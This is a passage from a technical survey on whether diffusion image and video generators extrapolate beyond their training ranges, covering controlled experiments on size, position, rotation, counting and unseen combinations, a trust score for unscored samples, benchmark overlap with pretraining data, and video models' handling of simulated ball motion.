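This check must also cover the unseen targets, because a measuring tool can fail outside its usual range. The standard method for separating a disc from its background sometimes picked out background noise when the disc was very small, so Sethi and colleagues added a special rule for such cases. They then tested their measurements on correctly drawn images from every split of the main tests, and all of them passed. Jeong and colleagues compressed and reconstructed real scenes, and the classifiers still labelled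 the results with nearly 100% accuracy.

### Known data and hidden data

The main advantage of training a generator from scratch on synthetic data is that the experimenter has a complete list of its training conditions. Kang and colleagues gave this reason for training their video models from scratch. The drawback is that the models are small and the pictures simple, so their successes and failures may not carry over to a commercial generator.

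Tests of a pretrained generator evaluate a system that people use, but its training data are often secret. If the generator draws nine cups correctly, it may have combined "nine" with "cups", or its training set may have contained many pictures of nine cups. Fine-tuning it on known examples does not rule out either explanation. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3, a large text-to-image generator, on 1,500 captioned images, so they knew exactly what they had added, but the earlier training still contributed to the result.

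Test examples that also appear in the training data can greatly affect a model's accuracy. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) examined ImageNet test images that also occurred in the training set. When the two copies had the same label, two standard classifiers were 100% accurate. When the labels differed, their accuracy fell to about 30%, which suggests that they often reproduced the training label. According to the study, leaks are usually impossible to identify in models that combine images and text, because developers tend not to disclose their training data fully.

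Examining a finished model is not yet a reliable way to tell whether its pretraining data included the test questions. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) used two detection methods to check for this in the language models OPT and OLMo2. The results were mostly inconclusive, but they suggested that the models had not memorised the test sets outright.

Researchers can also estimate the overlap for models whose training data are public. *OODBench* (2026) reports with 95% confidence that, for at least 90% of open vision-language models, the training data overlap in meaning with its out-of-distribution material by at most 5%. This is useful but much weaker evidence than leaving a condition out of training, because a 5% overlap could raise a test score by up to five percentage points, and an estimate for open models gives no direct evidence about closed ones.

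### How much do "zero-shot" benchmarks overlap with pretraining?

The best-known evidence comes from *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024), which counted how often 4,029 concepts from 27 benchmarks appeared in five large collections of captioned images. An image was included in a concept's count only if the caption named the concept and an image-tagging model found it in the picture. The paper then compared these counts with the results of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image generators.

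Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count f:

performance ≈ a + b · log₁₀ f.

Going from 100 examples of a concept to 1,000 therefore improved performance about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. To check whether near-copies of test images explained this pattern, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million and retrained CLIP on the rest. Its scores fell substantially, but frequency still predicted which concepts it recognised well. On a new test of 290 rare concepts, CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, and image generators often failed to draw things such as an ocarina.

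These results weaken the case for treating benchmark scores as evidence about unseen concepts. They did not measure performance on concepts absent from the training data, because a logarithmic axis cannot show a count of zero. For the generators, the main plots showed ratings of how attractive the pictures were, which is a poor measure of correctness. However, the study found similar trends in human ratings and in how well the pictures matched their prompts.

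Familiar distortions cause the same problem as familiar concepts. ImageNet-C, an older test, adds effects such as blur and noise to photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found similar images in LAION, a huge public collection taken from the web. They designed six stranger distortions, including pictures rebuilt as mosaics of other pictures. To estimate each test's distance from LAION, they calculated FID using CLIP features, and got about 70 for the new test and 40 for ImageNet-C. They also treated the models' lower accuracy as a sign of greater distance, but this is hard to interpret because a model that generalised well would make the test appear closer to LAION.

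Two studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about new combinations of familiar things. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) selected test photographs whose objects had each occurred in the training data, but never all together. When CLIP had to find the right photograph for a caption, it did about as well on these as on familiar combinations. Its success depended on the geometric mean of the individual objects' frequencies. For two objects that is √(f₁f₂), so one very rare object lowers the average sharply.

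In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) found that CLIP identifies objects less accurately when they appear in unusual pairs. They measured how much more often two words shared a caption than they would by chance, using the pointwise mutual information log[p(a, b)/(p(a)p(b))]. This distinguishes a rare pairing from a pairing of rare words. They then generated pictures containing both things and tested whether CLIP could identify one of them. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the least associated 5% of pairs than for the most associated 5%. Because a generator may draw unusual pairs less clearly, they also pasted small pictures of other objects into real photographs, and found a 10-point gap.

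The two findings are compatible, because CLIP can handle many combinations of objects that its training data lacked and still do worse on unusual ones. The studies also define novelty differently. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a photograph of three objects as new if the three had never appeared together, even if every pair had. They could also miss combinations when a caption left out an object or the tagging model overlooked it. Both studies concern recognition and retrieval, so they offer only indirect evidence about what an image generator can produce.

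Jeong and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3 counted more accurately for numbers that were more frequent in LAION's captions. To test whether frequency was the cause, they trained models from scratch on MOSAIC, with the counts either equally common or skewed as in LAION. The models counted poorly under both distributions when trained on 10,000 or 50,000 images, and improved under both with 100,000. Confining the spheres to cells of a simple layout also improved accuracy considerably. Large numbers of objects are rarer in captions and harder to arrange in a picture, so the correlation in Stable Diffusion 3 may partly reflect the difficulty of arranging them. A search of the training data can show that a target is absent or rare, but changing the data and retraining gives much stronger evidence about causes.

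### Scoring without target samples

All the measurements so far rely on a known right answer. A formula can check a disc, and an energy function can check some molecular structures, but there is no such check for a microscope image of a cell under an untried treatment. For such cases, Demirel and colleagues proposed a trust score that uses only the generated picture and real training images.

A pretrained image network turns each picture into a list of features, scaled to length 1. Call that list y. The realism term measures how far y lies from the average μ of the real training images:

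E(y) = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the real features. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to deviations in directions where real images vary a lot. The realism term R is an image's E minus the average E of real images, divided by the standard deviation of E, so a high R means the image is unusual.

The other term asks whether the picture fits each requested attribute better than the alternatives. For attribute k, such as cell type, the method averages the features of all real images with value v to get a prototype η(k, v). It calculates a distance d from y to each prototype, again allowing for the normal variation of real images. For a requested value t, the margin is

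M(k, t) = d(y, η(k, t)) − min d(y, η(k, v)),

where the minimum runs over all other values v. If someone requests glasses, a negative margin means that the picture is closer to the average face with glasses than to the average face without. The method standardises each margin against real images with the requested value, then averages over the attributes to get F. The trust score is T = R + F, and lower is better.

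The theory behind the margins requires reference coverage, which means that the data include one reference combination and every combination that differs from it in a single attribute. Demirel and colleagues proved that no smaller set of combinations can isolate the effect of every attribute value without further assumptions. When we start from one combination and change one attribute at a time, each additional combination introduces at most one new value. Under reference coverage, the data determine the margins with all other attributes held at their reference values.

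In practice, the method averages over all images with a given value, because a single combination may have too few images. This can mix up attributes, so if most blond people in the data are women, the prototype for blond hair will also reflect features of women's faces. Demirel and colleagues therefore compared the practical margins with the reference margins on real images. The two agreed on whether the requested value was the closest in at least 99% of cases for the four facial attributes and for cell type, but in only 80% of cases for siRNA treatments, many of which look alike.

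The experiments on CelebA faces used four yes-or-no attributes: male, smiling, blond hair and eyeglasses. Training covered only the five combinations with at most one attribute present, and testing covered all 16. The experiments on RxRx1 cell images used the 25 unseen combinations of cell type and treatment described earlier. In both, the method kept a generated picture if its trust score was no worse than a cutoff that excludes the worst-scoring 5% of real images. Demirel and colleagues compared the kept pictures with an equally large random selection.

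For this comparison they did use real images of the targets. They calculated the KID between generated and real images, then subtracted the KID between two sets of real images to remove the measurement floor. Selection reduced the remaining distance by 39% to 44% on CelebA, keeping 55% to 59% of the generated images. On RxRx1 the reduction was 39% to 42%, but only 4% to 6% of the generated images passed. The average trust score also ranked the combinations by difficulty in nearly the same order as the comparison with real images, with rank correlations of 0.96 on CelebA and 0.87 to 0.90 on RxRx1.

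Shared image features do not seem to explain why selecting images by trust score improves KID. The gains were just as large when the trust score used a different network from the KID calculation, and an independent program that measures cell shapes and textures also found the selected images closer to real ones. Selection removed the worst images, but by that program's measurements, the remaining images of unseen combinations still deviated from the real average by 0.54 to 0.83 standard deviations more than real images typically do. For combinations in the training data, the excess was only 0.02 to 0.06.

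The score can also save computing time by filtering out samples before they are finished. Demirel and colleagues trained a small network to predict the image features from the diffusion model's internal values during sampling. On CelebA, filtering after 83 of the 250 steps improved the distance by 33%. On RxRx1, selection without this network was worse than choosing at random, even though it used models trained to align their internal values with image features.

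A picture can have a good trust score and still be wrong. In the earlier example of a cell type that lacks the gene a treatment acts on, the correct picture shows a normal nucleus. But the treatment's prototype comes from other cell types, whose nuclei shrink, so the margin would be higher for a wrong picture with a shrunken nucleus. The realism term can also lower the score of a correct picture that is unlike the training data, such as one of a very large disc. The score works best for filtering out pictures that are broken or clearly mismatched, and a laboratory would still have to test the surprising pictures.

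### Reading a pass or a failure

The same score can have several causes, and most of them call for a different experiment. The table lists the main ones.

| Outcome | Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The model learned a rule that reaches the target | Test farther away, repeat the training, and compare with the nearest-support baseline |
| Pass | The training data or a pretrained part included the target | Train from scratch on listed data, and search the data behind every part |
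| Pass | The target is inside the support in another description | Choose the split again using that description |
| Pass | The input encoding already contains part of the rule | Retrain with another encoding on the same data |
| Pass | The metric accepts wrong outputs | Score deliberate errors, and report the size of the error |
| Failure | The model learned no rule that reaches the target | Rule out the other causes, then compare the outputs with the nearest training value |
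| Failure | The encoding breaks beyond the training range | Retrain with an encoding that continues smoothly |
| Failure | The decoder cannot draw the target | Encode and decode correct pictures of the target |
| Failure | The measuring tool misreads correct outputs | Run the tool on correct pictures of the target |
| Failure | The target has no clear right answer | Define the correct output before testing |

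Several explanations can apply at once. In the rotation test of Sethi and colleagues, the model received the sine and cosine of the angle. These values repeat after 360 degrees, so the encoding joins the two ends of the training range, and filling the gap between them looks much like interpolation. Drawing every missing angle correctly is still a useful result, but the designers supplied part of the relation through the encoding. That was a sensible choice, and a fair account of the result should credit it.

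The way an input is encoded can also cause failures. Sethi and colleagues compared feeding in the radius as a plain number with the common alternative of converting it into sines and cosines of many frequencies. Both kinds of model were perfect on the training radii. Outside that range, accuracy was 51.5% with the plain number and 7.1% with the sines and cosines, which was also the score of the nearest-support baseline. Someone who had tried only the sines and cosines might have concluded that diffusion models cannot extrapolate size at all.

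The decoder needs a similar check. When the same study trained models on compressed codes, accuracy on unseen radii fell to 7.1%. Dividing the code into 64 pieces instead of 16 raised accuracy to 36.1% with compression still in place, so a decoder unable to draw such discs could explain at most part of the drop. Reconstructing correct target pictures tests the decoder by itself. If the reconstructions are good, the decoder can draw the target from the right code, but the diffusion model may still fail to produce that code.

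Some requests have no correct answer. A disc of radius 40 does not fit on a canvas 64 pixels wide, and a request for 4.5 discs could mean four discs and a half-disc, or nothing sensible. Sethi and colleagues stopped at radius 30, where the disc still has 2 pixels of space on each side. In biology, the limits are harder to see in advance. If a treatment kills every cell of a certain type, no living treated cell of that type exists, so no generated picture of one should count as a success.

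## How far do image generators extrapolate?

Before diffusion models became common, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, trained GANs and variational autoencoders on pictures in which they controlled the number, colour, size and location of the objects. When every training picture had exactly six dots, the generators drew between four and nine. When every training circle was either 30% or 40% red, the generators most often drew circles that were about 35% red. The generators reproduced the training combinations of features almost exactly when there were only 10 to 20 of them, but also produced many new combinations when there were about 100.

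These generators were unconditional, so experimenters could not request seven dots, and a picture with seven showed only a departure from the training distribution. Conditional generators allow a more direct test, because the experimenter can request a value outside the training range and measure the output.

### The Visual Generative Lab

Sethi and colleagues built the Visual Generative Lab to run such tests on diffusion models trained from scratch. Their standard model is a small Diffusion Transformer with about 22 million parameters, which cuts each 64×64-pixel image into patches and processes them together with the requested value. For each factor, they trained it on 10,000 simple pictures with three random seeds (ten for rotation) and generated 20 pictures per request.

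All the models scored 100% on the training values. The table shows the other results averaged over seeds, with the standard deviation between seeds for extrapolation.

| Factor | Training range | Requests outside it | Correct if | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Radius 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels | Overlap is at least 0.90 | 96.8% | 51.5% ± 7.5 |
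| Position | Up to 18 pixels from the centre, horizontally and vertically | 320 positions, 4.6 or 5.8 pixels outside the training square | Within 2 pixels | 97.4% | 29.7% ± 16.8 |
| Rotation | 45 to 315 degrees | 0 to 44 and 316 to 359 degrees | Within 5 degrees | 100% | 68.0% ± 28.9 |
| Count | 2 to 7 discs | 0, 1, 8 and 9 discs | Exact | Not tested | 52.5% ± 34.5 |

The nearest-support baseline scores at most 11.2% on any of these extrapolation tests, so the models did more than copy the closest training value. How far they extrapolated depended on the factor.

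The limit for size is fairly sharp. Above the training range, all three runs drew most discs correctly up to radius 24. Two still succeeded at 25 and one at 26, but none did from 27 to 30. Below the range, all three succeeded at radius 3, one at radius 2 and none at radius 1. Discs above the upper limit became squarish, but they still overlapped the correct disc more than a disc of radius 20 would have, so the models kept responding to the requested radius even when they no longer drew the disc accurately.

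Single runs of two models suggest that this limit moves with the training range. A model trained on discs with radii from 11 to 26 succeeded up to at least radius 32, while one trained on radii from 9 to 16 succeeded only up to 18. Neither the canvas nor a general inability to draw large discs explains the limit.

Accuracy fell sooner for position, to 49% at 4.6 pixels outside the training square and 11% at 5.8 pixels. The models tended to place distant discs too close to the training square, and sometimes drew several discs or added a stray fragment.

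The count models differed most from one another. One usually drew 1, 8 or 9 discs correctly but almost never left the canvas empty when asked for zero, while another succeeded only at zero. The layout also made counting easy, since the training discs sat on a regular grid with 7 pixels between neighbours. In a version with larger discs at random positions and a shorter training schedule, the model drew only 54.7% of its training counts correctly.

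Training on more images did not improve extrapolation. Sethi and colleagues trained models on 10,000, 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 images for nearly the same number of steps, and tested them on a slightly easier set of requests. From the smallest training set to the largest, extrapolation accuracy went from 77.6% to 80.4% for size, from 67.7% to 73.5% for position, from 81.2% to 64.2% for rotation and from 14.6% to 13.3% for count. All these changes were within the variation between seeds. The additional images came from the same training ranges, so none showed a larger radius or a missing angle.

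The averages in the table also depend on how far each test goes beyond the training range. For requests outside that range by no more than one sixth of its width, size scored 100%, rotation 68.0% and position 29.7%.

### Ten rotation models with the same training data

The ten rotation models had identical training data and settings and differed only in their seeds. Inside the training range they were almost indistinguishable. Each scored 100% on both training and interpolated angles, with average errors of 0.24 to 0.37 degrees on the first and 0.52 to 0.57 degrees on the second. Outside the range, they fell into three groups:

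| Runs | Average error outside the range | Accuracy outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Four that extrapolated everywhere | 0.5 to 1.9 degrees | 99.9% to 100% |
| Three with middling results | 8 to 15 degrees | 32% to 63% |
| Three that collapsed near 0 degrees | 43 to 59 degrees | 37% to 53% |

The mean accuracy of 68.0% is misleading because no run scored between 63.2% and 99.9%. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish the middling runs from the collapsed ones, since an arrow that is 10 degrees off and a shapeless blob both fail the 5-degree test. The average error does distinguish them. The collapses occurred within about 15 degrees of 0, the angle farthest from the training range, where one of the models drew X-shaped blobs instead of arrows. Ten runs are too few to say how common this is, because three collapses in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 60%.

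The four complete successes depended partly on encoding the angle as its sine and cosine, a periodic input that joins the two ends of the training range. The network still has to do some extrapolation with this encoding, because the cosine of 0 degrees is 1, while the cosines of the training angles only reach about 0.71. The seed evidently affected how each model handled this larger input.

A periodic input is also not enough if the training angles are sparse. One model with the same encoding was trained on angles 30 degrees apart, between 45 and 285 degrees. It scored perfectly on those angles but 14.7% outside their range. In a separate test that combined rotation with position, Sethi and colleagues used four training angles and an encoding that does not repeat after 360 degrees. Those models drew nearly every unseen arrow at the nearest training angle. Both the spacing and the encoding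 had changed, so it is unclear which was responsible.

### Why design choices matter

Sethi and colleagues also changed one part of the standard model at a time. The table lists the average extrapolation accuracy for three of the factors.

| Model | Size | Rotation | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.5% | 68.0% | 52.5% |
| Values encoded as sines and cosines of many frequencies | 7.1% | 26.6% | 20.4% |
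| Rotary encoding, which turns a learned vector by amounts that depend on the value | 9.9% | 38.1% | 36.3% |
| Compressed codes instead of pixels | 7.1% | 21.2% | 48.8% |
| U-Net, which shrinks the image in stages and enlarges it again | 21.2% | 11.2% | 79.6% |
| Larger transformer, with about 306 million parameters | 44.5% | 62.0% | 72.1% |

How the request was encoded had a large effect. In the standard model, the first layer multiplies the radius by learned weights, so raising the radius from 20 to 21 changes the layer's output by the same amount as raising it from 19 to 20. When the radius is instead encoded as sines and cosines of many frequencies, the encoded values at 25 need not continue any trend seen up to 20.

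Results were even worse when each value was given as a sentence, which CLIP's text encoder turned into a list of numbers. The model still scored 100% on the training values for size and rotation. But it got only 13.3% of interpolated sizes right and none of the extrapolated ones, and its accuracy on rotation fell to 60.9% between training angles and 8.4% outside their range. There was only one run per factor, but the results are consistent with the model treating each sentence as a separate label and learning little about the order of the numbers.

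Models that worked on compressed codes also extrapolated worse, probably in part because each code had only 16 pieces. At a resolution of 128×128, a model whose codes had 64 pieces extrapolated size and position about as well as the pixel models, but its rotation accuracy was still only 13.7%, close to that of the weakest pixel run.

The U-Net had the best average on count but only matched the nearest-support baseline on rotation. Making the transformer about 14 times larger did not raise the averages for size or rotation, but it did raise those for count and position, with wide variation between seeds. Using the condition to adjust the network's internal activations, another common way of supplying it, raised position accuracy from 29.7% to 61.5% and lowered size accuracy to 31.0%.

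These results suggest that inductive bias is a main cause of the failures. In the rotation test, every version in the table had perfect accuracy inside the training range, but accuracy outside it ranged from 11.2% to 68.0%. No version was best on every factor, so a fix for one failure may make another worse. Sethi and colleagues changed one component at a time, so their results cannot show how several changes would work together.

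In this comparison, Sethi and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicted extrapolation accuracy from the factor and the model's design. It explained 54.0% of the variation among 103 trained models, and adding each model's interpolation accuracy raised this only to 55.3%.

### Unseen combinations

Generators did much better when they had seen each requested value in training and only the combination was new. Sethi and colleagues tested this with four shapes and eight colours, which make 32 combinations. They trained on 8, 16 or 24 of these, using 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images in total. At a given total, including more combinations meant fewer images of each. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose consistently with the number of combinations in training. When that number was fixed, adding more images of each combination brought no consistent gain.

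In a larger set of runs, each with about 15,000 images, accuracy on unseen combinations of four shapes and eight colours averaged 38.4% at 25% coverage, 89.6% at 50% and 100% at 75%. Sethi and colleagues also varied the number of shapes and colours. When each shape appeared with an average of two colours in training, accuracy was about 40%. With six or more colours per shape, every model reached 100%. A likely reason is that training images of squares in only two colours provide little evidence that shape and colour can vary separately.

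Higher coverage also improved accuracy for most other pairs of factors. When Sethi and colleagues raised nominal coverage from 25% to 75%, accuracy on count rose from 38.2% to 97.4% for new combinations of count and colour, and accuracy on size rose from 46.3% to 99.7% for new combinations of size and position. The number of images grew along with coverage in these tests, so the fixed-budget experiment is better evidence that coverage itself was responsible.

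Shape with count was the exception. At 75% coverage, only 10.0% of pictures had the right shapes, and 46.4% had the right number of objects. In 79% of the pictures, neighbouring objects touched and merged. The training objects stood close together in a row, which probably made merging more likely. But the models did well on the colour and count test, where the discs had the same spacing, so spacing alone does not explain the failure.

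Jeong and colleagues also found that accuracy on unseen pairs in their rendered scenes fell as they removed more pairs from training. Accuracy held up best for pairs of two objects' colours, less well for colour with count, and worst for colour with the direction from one object to another. Wrong counts were usually off by one and wrong colours were usually similar to the right one, but wrong directions were scattered. Larger training sets helped in all three tasks, unlike in Sethi and colleagues' shape and colour test, but accuracy still fell with fewer pairs in training.

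Extrapolation also depends on the training method. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) compared a Diffusion Transformer with MaskGIT, which fills in missing parts of an image by choosing from a fixed list of codes. In one test, they trained both models on photographs of faces with four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smile. The diffusion model drew convincing faces for the unseen combinations, while MaskGIT distorted them. In experiments with simple shapes, a variant that still filled in missing parts but predicted continuous values did much better, so the main problem was predicting discrete codes.

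The diffusion model also usually failed to combine factors reliably when Farid and colleagues left each factor out of the training labels 10% of the time, even if the test request specified all of them. Ordinary captions leave out far more, which could be one reason large text-to-image models need such varied data.

### When one factor leaves its range

A request can also take one factor outside its training range while the others stay inside. Ideally, any errors would be limited to that factor. Sethi and colleagues found that they mostly were, except when the factor was position.

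One model, trained on size, position, shape and colour together at 75% coverage, scored 100% on every factor for new combinations of familiar values. An unseen size lowered size accuracy to 54.6% and left the other three at 100%. An unseen position lowered position accuracy to zero, shape accuracy to 32.0% and size accuracy to 79.5%, while colour stayed at 100%. In 65% of these pictures, the object was too malformed to match any of the shapes.

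Models trained on only two factors gave similar results. With an out-of-range position, accuracy on familiar sizes dropped from 99.7% to 8.9%, and accuracy on familiar angles from 100% to 54.4%. A new position can therefore stop the model from drawing an intact object, whereas a new size usually affects only the size. This limits how well single-factor tests can predict a generator's behaviour on a request with several parts.

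### From simple shapes to richer pictures

Sethi and colleagues repeated the single-factor tests with textured backgrounds, shading and more varied colours, using the easier set of extrapolation requests. Size accuracy fell from 77.3% to 56.9%, while position and count accuracy hardly changed. Rotation accuracy rose from 66.0% to 86.3%, but it varies so much between seeds that the rise may be due to chance. Extrapolation was still limited, but the exact limits differed between the two kinds of picture.

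To test scenes closer to ordinary ones, Jeong and colleagues rendered pairs of realistic objects that could partly hide one another. Accuracy on unseen pairs again fell as they left more pairs out of training, and the models often drew only one object. The researchers also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on captioned images of more realistic scenes. Its training loss fell steadily on both counting and spatial relations, but its accuracy improved on spatial relations and fell on counting.

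Another limit is that the models in the Visual Generative Lab receive exact numbers for the relevant factors, while users of commercial generators type sentences. The poor results with CLIP's text encoder suggest that this difference could matter as much as the realism of the pictures.

### Pretrained models and exact requests

Sethi and colleagues gave eight pretrained text-to-image models simple prompts for red circles and arrows on a white background. The prompts specified one to ten objects, one of nine positions, one of six diameters or one of eight directions. The best model, FLUX.2 klein, scored 89.4% on position, 74.4% on rotation and 58.0% on count.

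None of the eight models beat chance on size, even though the test accepted errors of up to 25%. When the requested diameter increased by 100 pixels, the measured diameter increased by only 1 to 8 pixels on average. The prompts may lie within the models' training support, but the models did not connect words about size to the size of the object, which is a more basic problem than failing to extrapolate.

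Image generators are similarly weak at large counts. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked five open models for different numbers of the same object, keeping the starting noise fixed. People who did not know the requested numbers counted the objects in 3,088 pictures. The main measure was how often the larger request produced more objects, excluding ties. For requests between two and eight, it did so 80% to 99% of the time.

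For requests between 12 and 25, the share was 47% for FLUX.1-dev and 57% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where a generator that ignored the number would get about 50%. FLUX.2 klein reached 73% and Qwen-Image 78%, so these two still followed the number loosely. Exact accuracy can hide this difference, because even a simulated generator that roughly follows the request would produce the exact number only 5% to 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on requests from 12 to 30.

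Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium can draw large groups of objects. It drew the requested number in 59% of pictures when Yue and Vance started sampling from a noisy grid containing that many objects, compared with 4% from the prompt alone. The grid supplied the count, so this was not zero-shot extrapolation, but the result shows that much of the difficulty lies in turning the number word into a layout.

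*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) extended the range to 100 objects. Its score is 1 for an exact count and falls as the relative error grows. For prompts with one kind of object, FLUX.2 dev's score dropped from 0.56 for counts up to 25 to 0.08 for counts above 75. Across all the systems tested, prompts asking for a grid scored higher than prompts asking for a random arrangement or a natural scene. Above 50 objects, human counters agreed much less with one another, so scores in that range are rough. The benchmark's OpenAI images came from DALL-E 3 in early 2025, so they are weak evidence about current products.

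Newer commercial models have improved, but they still often fail strict requests. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, note that scores on GenEval, an older prompt-following benchmark, have risen from 0.61 to about 0.90. They wrote 801 harder prompts, such as one for 23 dice that add up to 131, and counted a picture as correct only if it met every hard requirement. Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 23.9% overall and 17.1% in the quantity and precision category, where OpenAI's image models rose from 2.7% for GPT-Image-1 to 13.2% for GPT-Image-2.5.

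GPT-6 Astra, a language model that drew the pictures by writing code, scored 40.8% on quantity and precision. Code can specify a number or a position, which avoids some of the difficulty of turning words into a layout. GPT-Image-2.5's overall score rose from 14.9% to 33.0% when another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote its prompts, so some of its failures came from working out what to draw. Hu and colleagues chose the prompts for their difficulty, so the scores do not measure performance in everyday use.

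### Rare and counterfactual requests

Other tests use prompts for things that rarely appear in training images. *RADIANCE* (2026) gives the example of a dolphin with thorns. A model may have learned what both dolphins and thorns look like, but it can still leave out the thorns because dolphins don't usually have them.

Image generators do measurably but only moderately worse on simple pairs of concepts when the pair is rare. Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, tested ten open models on 113 rare pairs and a common counterpart for each. A vision-language model graded the results from 0 to 1. The ten models scored 0.92 to 0.99 on the common pairs and 0.80 to 0.90 on the rare ones. This fits the controlled results, in which models with enough coverage handled many new combinations.

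Prompts that changed a law of nature were harder, even when they described the visible result. Under one of the two automatic judges, Qwen-Image's score fell from 0.80 on ordinary prompts to 0.38 on these, and Nano Banana Pro's from 0.93 to 0.76. When the prompts stated the altered law but not its result, the scores fell further, to 0.23 and 0.67. Replacing the names of familiar objects or attributes with descriptions raised the scores of all ten open models, but by at most 0.09. Learned word associations therefore seem to explain only a small part of the drop.

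These tests cannot establish strict extrapolation, because a rare pair may still appear in a training set of billions of images. Xue (2025) studied objects that were new to the models in *Can generative models generate novel objects the same as familiar objects?*, and people judged that in some settings the models had learned them less well than familiar ones. But Xue first tuned the prompts on examples of each new object, so that test was not zero-shot either.

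## Do video generators learn laws of motion?

A video can look right in every frame and still show motion that breaks the laws of physics. This matters to people who hope to use video generators as world models, which are simulators that predict what will happen next, for instance so that a robot can plan its movements. Such a simulator would need to handle speeds, sizes and arrangements of objects that were not in its training videos. Researchers can test this ability strictly with videos of simulated motion, because they know the correct continuation of each one.

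### Balls in a simulator

Much of the later work on this question refers to an experiment by Kang and colleagues, who simulated three kinds of motion. In uniform motion, a ball moves horizontally at a constant speed. In a collision, two balls of different sizes meet head-on and bounce apart without losing energy. In the third, a ball starts with a horizontal speed and falls under gravity along a parabola. Each video has 32 frames, a tenth of a second apart. The generator receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out how fast each ball is moving, and produces the rest.

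Kang and colleagues trained diffusion models with about 22, 90 and 310 million parameters on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos of each kind of motion. The training videos showed balls with radii from 0.7 to 1.5 and speeds from 1 to 4, in a world 10 units wide. The tests outside this range used radii of 0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2, speeds of 0 to 0.8 or 4.5 to 6, or both. The same laws applied in training and testing, so a model that had learned that a ball keeps its speed would have needed no other rule to predict uniform motion in these tests.

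Their measure, the velocity error, is the average difference between a ball's velocity in the generated video and in the simulator, over all balls and usable frames. For collisions, the average includes only frames after the impact.

For uniform motion inside the training range, the smallest model, trained on 30,000 videos, had an error of 0.022. The 310-million-parameter model, trained on 3 million videos, had an error of 0.012, close to the measurement floor of 0.010. Outside the training range, the larger model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as high as its error inside the range.

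More training data and a larger model did not help there. The middle-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as the number of training videos rose from 30,000 to 3 million, and a model with 456 million parameters was no better. In collisions and falls, too, errors were about ten or more times as large outside the range as inside it. When Kang and colleagues gave the model the initial state of a collision as numbers, the errors outside the range rose slightly, and when they gave it as text, the errors rose much more.

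The models worked on compressed codes, but compression does not explain the failure. Kang and colleagues used the compressor from Stable Video Diffusion, a video generator, to compress and reconstruct correct videos with out-of-range speeds and sizes, and the velocity error was only 0.0107.

The error of 0.427 is an average over balls with an unfamiliar radius, an unfamiliar speed, or both. A baseline that copied the closest training speed would be off by 0.2 to 1 for the slow balls and by 0.5 to 2 for the fast ones. If the three kinds of test were equally common and the speeds evenly spread, its average error would be about 0.7. By this rough estimate, the models did better than the baseline but were still far from correct.

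### Gaps and edges

Kang and colleagues then removed chosen speeds from the training data to see where the errors begin. In the most extreme case, the training balls moved only at speeds of 1 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4. When the first three frames showed an intermediate speed, the generated ball tended to slow down or speed up towards one of these two bands. With a narrower gap, the model reproduced most of the missing speeds correctly. Adding back a few speeds in the middle also helped, even though the training set stayed at 200,000 videos.

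Kang and colleagues mirrored training videos from left to right unless they stated otherwise, which affects how to read the main test. A ball with velocity 3 also appears with velocity −3, so the training velocities run from −4 to −1 and from 1 to 4. Slow test balls therefore fall in the gap between these two ranges, and only the fast ones lie outside the full range of training velocities.

In the collision experiments, each pair of initial speeds for the two balls was a point in a plane, and the training data left out one or more square regions of that plane. When training points surrounded a missing square, the error after the collision was about as low as for speeds covered by the training data. The error was large for speeds outside the convex hull of the training points.

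The physics gives no reason for a change at that boundary. If the balls have masses m₁ and m₂ and velocities v₁ and v₂, the first ball's velocity after an elastic collision is

v₁′ = [(m₁ − m₂)v₁ + 2m₂v₂] / (m₁ + m₂).

For given masses, this is a linear formula that holds both inside and outside the hull. A model that had learned the formula should have done well in both regions. A flexible curve fitted to the surrounding examples would do well inside the hull and become less accurate outside it, which is the pattern Kang and colleagues found.

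### Imitating the nearest case

Kang and colleagues describe the models' behaviour as "case-based", meaning that a model in an unfamiliar situation imitates the closest training example. Part of their evidence comes from two models trained on videos of balls with speeds of 2.5 to 4. The first model's training videos showed only balls moving from left to right, while the second's also included mirrored videos. Both models then had to continue videos of slower balls, with speeds of 1 to 2.5.

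The first model made the slow balls move too fast. The second sometimes made them turn round after the three given frames, which breaks the law of inertia. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had matched the slow ball to a mirrored video. If so, the match was not based on closeness in velocity, because a ball with velocity 1 is nearer to 2.5 than to −2.5. The model may have confused the two directions because a slow ball hardly moves in three frames, so its direction is harder to read from the pixels.

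Experiments compared colour, size, velocity and shape in pairs to find out which features decide what the model treats as close to a training example. Each training set contained two of the four possible combinations, and the test used the other two. After training on red balls and blue squares, the model turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 test videos. After training on small red balls and large blue ones, it kept the colour and changed the size in all 202 test videos. Across the comparisons, when two features conflicted, the model kept the one that comes earlier in the order colour, size, velocity, shape, and changed the other.

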